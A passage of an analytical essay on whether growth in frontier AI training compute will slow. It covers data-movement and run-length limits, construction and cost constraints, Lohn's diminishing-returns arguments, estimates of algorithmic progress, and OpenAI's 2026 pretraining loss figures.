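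In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated that in a three-month training run, chips start to lose much of their time to communication above about 10^28 FLOP. They found that such a run is impossible above about 10^31 FLOP, even if the developer accepts very poor efficiency. They added that larger batches or models with fewer layers could raise both limits.

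Astra used about a tenth of the compute at which the delays become serious. If compute grew fivefold a year from there, it would reach that level in early 2028. The old trendline reached that level in December 2023 and the second limit in about October 2026. The calculation supports Lohn and Musser's conclusion that communication delays would help break the trend within a few years.

### Newer arguments for a slowdown

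More recent arguments are about whether growth of four to five times a year can last. One is that training runs cannot keep getting longer. Epoch AI found that they had lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020 and that runs longer than about nine months are inefficient. A developer that starts early gets more training time but must use older chips and algorithms. If those improve at a combined exponential rate g, the effective computing power of a run of length T that finishes on a fixed date is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is highest when T = 1/g. Epoch's rates are threefold a year for algorithms and 1.35-fold for hardware, so g is about 1.4 and the best length is 8.6 months.

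On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length in May 2027, though the 90 percent interval is August 2025 to September 2029. Without longer runs, growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, building faster or training across more sites.

In 2025, however, Epoch AI argued that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. A company can rent a few thousand chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data center takes one to two years, and building a chip factory takes four to five. Investors want to see what each expansion earns before they pay for the next, so longer projects mean slower growth. On the trend at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute in about 2030, but the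 delays would push that to about 2035. Training runs could keep growing fivefold annually for another year or two if companies gave them a larger share of their chips.

Epoch itself raised several objections to the argument. xAI had built Colossus in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have the money, and better tests of a model's economic value might let investors decide sooner. Construction times have since been about as long as assumed in the argument, with a gigawatt-scale data center taking 2.1 years according to the dashboard. Investors have been less cautious than assumed. In the argument, OpenAI's compute spending grew 2.2-fold a year, but the company planned to triple it in 2026. Anthropic's lenders also committed tens of billions of dollars before its revenue began to grow rapidly.

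Cost may become a limit later. Epoch AI calculated that once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, fourfold annual growth in computing power would require AI capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. The economy could support that only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. Epoch did not expect progress to stop, because even flat spending would keep adding chips.

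*Slowdown After 2028* considers a $140 billion training system in 2028 just about plausible, but not a $770 billion one in 2030 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success. If budgets stopped growing, training compute would grow only as fast as chips get cheaper, by a factor of about 1.4 a year. At that rate, it would take another 22 years to repeat the 2,000-fold increase that the essay expects between 2022 and 2028.

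Readers of the essay objected that chip makers would cut their large profit margins once demand stopped growing. The author replied that even eliminating the margins would save less than three years. Another reader expected factories to keep increasing their output, so that compute would grow about 1.56-fold a year. At that rate, the next 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years.

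## What Lohn said later about the returns to scaling

Cost, chip supply and parallel training limit how much compute a developer can get. In *Scaling AI*, the 2023 brief with the kinked trend line, Lohn added that developers might also stop wanting more, because each increase in spending buys a smaller improvement than the last. He thought these diminishing returns were probably why growth in the compute used to train the largest models had slowed. The timing is evidence against this explanation, because growth slowed around 2018 and then held fairly steady while models became far more expensive.

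### What ten times the money buys

Lohn's main example comes from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI had models of several sizes attempt 23 fairly easy programming problems many times each. For each problem, the researchers took the logarithm of the share of attempts that worked, then averaged the logarithms across the problems. That average, with its sign flipped to make it positive, follows a power law, so each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies it by the same fraction.

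A negative mean log pass rate is hard for most readers to picture, so Lohn converted both axes of OpenAI's chart. The chart showed compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, and he converted this to dollars by multiplying it by $100 million, roughly what Altman had said the model cost. He converted the other axis from logarithms to the chance that a program works. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures.

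| Training budget | Success rate (Lohn) | Failure rate | Success rate on a pure power law through the first two rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 64% | 36% | 64% |
| $100 million | 74% | 26% | 74% |
| $1 billion | 80% | 20% | 82% |
| $1 trillion | 91% | 9% | 94% |

The first tenfold increase gains ten points and the second gains six. The next three together gain eleven.

Some of this flattening comes from measuring success, which can't exceed 100 percent, so even steady improvement has to level off near the top. The failure rates look much less discouraging, since each tenfold increase removes about a quarter of the remaining failures throughout the table. Whether that reduction is worth ten times the money depends on how much a failure costs.

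The data also leave the far end of the curve very uncertain. In an endnote, Lohn calculated that reaching a 94.4 percent success rate by scale alone would cost over a quadrillion dollars, while the pure power law gives about $1.6 trillion. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 600, though nobody could pay either sum for a training run.

He chose 94.4 percent because it was the record on this programming test in November 2023, held by an adapted version of GPT-4. To Lohn, this showed that ingenuity could achieve more than spending. The comparison is slightly imprecise because the record probably covers the whole test, while his curve covers only 23 of its problems. But it still holds when both scores come from the same benchmark listing, where plain GPT-4 scored 67 percent. Adaptation therefore cut the failure rate from 33 percent to under 6 percent without anyone training a larger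 model.

A bigger problem is that the dollar axis holds prices and methods at their 2023 levels. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, better training techniques and data make models about three times cheaper to develop each year. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year. Together, these gains make a fixed budget go 4.5 times further each year, so after about 18 months $100 million buys what used to cost $1 billion. Lohn's curve describes a developer's choices at one moment, and the whole field moves along it much faster than budgets grow.

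Lohn conceded that small gains might justify rising costs, because they could "unlock" valuable or dangerous abilities. He gave the example of multiplication, where one wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong. A model that gets each digit right 80 percent of the time will get a ten-digit answer right about 11 percent of the time. At 95 percent per digit, it will succeed about 60 percent of the time. A modest technical improvement can likewise matter a great deal for long tasks with many steps. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* still describes larger models as "a viable path to further progress".

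### Running costs and the demand for large models

Larger models also cost more to run. Under the Chinchilla result, parameters and training text should grow in proportion, so the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute. The cost of producing each token grows with the number of parameters. By this rule, a model that costs 100 times as much to train costs ten times as much to run. Lohn's version of the formula gives a cost of about $0.24 per thousand tokens for GPT-4, twice what OpenAI charged.

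He expected companies to avoid such costs by training smaller models than Chinchilla's ratio recommends and storing each parameter in fewer bits. These changes brought his estimate down to about $0.04. He was right about the incentive. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) points out that frontier models are now overtrained by up to 100 times relative to Chinchilla's ratio. But overtraining means training a smaller model on more text, which also takes compute. The pressure to cut running costs has therefore changed how developers use their training compute but given them little reason to use less of it.

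Lohn's other evidence was weaker. He took the lengthening gaps between OpenAI's GPT models as a sign of slowing growth, and found it believable that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 in mid-2023. If the gap of about 1,000 days before GPT-4 had doubled again, GPT-5 would have arrived in September 2028. OpenAI released it in August 2025, less than 900 days after GPT-4, and GPT-6 Astra followed about 13 months later.

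He also looked at downloads from Hugging Face, the main public repository for AI models. In July 2023, its two most popular language models had only 110 million and 561 million parameters, and each had over 40 million downloads a month. Models with more than a billion parameters seemed to be hundreds or thousands of times less popular. Within Meta's LLaMA family, the version with 7 billion parameters got 25 times as many downloads as the one with 65 billion.

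Lohn noted that the most capable models were proprietary and so not on Hugging Face, which could bias the data against users who needed them. This is a serious limitation. Download counts also understate the use of large models in general, because a company can serve millions of people from its own copies without any of them downloading the model. Anthropic, for example, doesn't offer its Claude models for download, yet it takes in billions of dollars a quarter.

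Demand for small models can support large training runs. Lohn discussed distillation, in which a company uses an expensive general model's output to train cheaper specialized ones. He worried that competitors could do the same with a few hundred dollars' worth of output and undercut the company that had paid for the original model.

Earlier in 2023, Lohn, Musser and three colleagues surveyed more than 400 AI researchers in universities and companies. From this and related work, CSET concluded that talent probably constrained most researchers more than compute did, and that compute "isn't the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were". Lohn cited the survey in *Scaling AI* because the vast majority of researchers were not developing the general-purpose models that need extreme scale. Even among top researchers, compute needs varied by several orders of magnitude.

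The survey fits the advice that he and Musser gave in 2022, to favor talent over buying compute. It is useful to a government deciding how to support ordinary research, but it is poor evidence about the frontier, because a handful of companies build the largest models and their needs have little to do with those of a typical researcher.

### Compute or algorithms

According to CSET's summary of the 2022 brief, the next decade of AI "can't rely exclusively" on more computing power. The word "exclusively" makes this claim almost certain to be right. It is harder to tell whether algorithms have become more important relative to compute, which depends on how fast each is improving.

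*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the gain was about fourfold. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated about threefold by tracking what it costs to run models on benchmarks and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Epoch's figure is for training models and Gundlach's is for running them, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they measured the same thing.

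If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year and training compute fivefold, their combined growth is fifteenfold, with compute accounting for about 60 percent of it on a logarithmic scale and algorithms about 40 percent. Lohn and Musser's figures for 2012 to 2018, a 25-fold gain in efficiency and a 300,000-fold rise in compute, put the algorithms' share at about 20 percent. The comparison is rough because the older efficiency figure is for image recognition, but it suggests that progress shifted toward algorithms, as Lohn and Musser predicted, and that compute still contributes more.

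The two may not separate so neatly, though. Patel and Han paired a public model design from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained small models using the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better designs reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the other estimates.

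Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, about two million times less than GPT-4. They suspect that careful data selection helps small models more than large ones. They also think newer designs mattered mainly because they made huge runs possible, by keeping training stable and within memory and bandwidth limits. Tests on small models miss most of that benefit. This is algorithmic progress, but it benefits only developers who keep adding compute.

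Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are the strongest evidence for Lohn's view that progress would come from more inventive methods. OpenAI released the first one in September 2024. Since then, the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points among models that don't reason this way.

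But several things changed at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* explains that models began to produce reasoning text at about the time that developers began doing much more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and using more compute for each answer. The last two are forms of scaling. They did not help everywhere, since progress did not accelerate on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The growth in reinforcement learning also created another use for compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could keep increasing reinforcement learning at the same rate for only one or two years before they reached the limits of their computing infrastructure.

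### What OpenAI's loss figures can attribute to compute

In November 2026, OpenAI released figures for the first stage of training alone, in which a model learns to predict text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should track progress by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct next token, then averaging the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A lower number means better predictions.

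overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. These scores mean that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37 to 40 and then 47 percent. This bears out Lohn's concession about small gains, since an improvement of seven percentage points over GPT-4 accompanied the new mathematical results, although reinforcement learning also contributed.

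*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, then fitted a kinked line to the losses of 13 OpenAI models, much as Lohn had done with compute. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times faster. METR now gives a range of four to ten times, depending on the fit, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

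Steady growth in compute alone cannot explain this. Under a standard scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by less than the one before, so if compute grows at a constant rate, loss should fall more and more slowly. A sudden acceleration requires a jump in compute, better methods or data, or some combination. OpenAI's chart plots loss against dates, so it cannot show which of these happened. Raschka wanted to see loss plotted against training FLOP instead.

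OpenAI's base models barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from reasoning and other later stages of training, except for GPT-4.5's larger size. Lohn's prediction looks good for this one leading company over those years. His suspicion that OpenAI had slowed down also looks more plausible, although the gaps between releases were poor evidence for it.

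The flat years may have had a different cause from the one Lohn gave. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the LessWrong forum, gw (2026) attributes them to OpenAI's failure to scale up pretraining, not to reluctance to pay for it. In gw's account, the company fixed its technical problems in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated research, and then used computing capacity it had been unable to exploit. gw offers this as the default hypothesis, not as an established fact. If it is right, the acceleration came partly from better algorithms and partly from a delayed effect of compute. GPT-6 Astra used about 50 times as much compute as GPT-4, so both could have contributed.

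The curve's shape may be partly due to how it was measured. OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the chart corrects for that. The sample of test data is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be an artifact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

Loss also leaves out what happens after pretraining. Kaplan (2026) made this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, when he published Anthropic's loss curve. Large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised the models' capabilities, including their scores on Epoch's index, while barely changing their loss, as Techkoll reports. The reverse seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2026, when loss began to fall much faster but neither Epoch's index nor METR's rose correspondingly faster. METR's researchers tentatively suggest that models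 also differ in how well they use long outputs, which affects benchmark scores but not loss. Even a chart of loss against FLOP would therefore leave out the compute that developers spend on reinforcement learning and longer answers.
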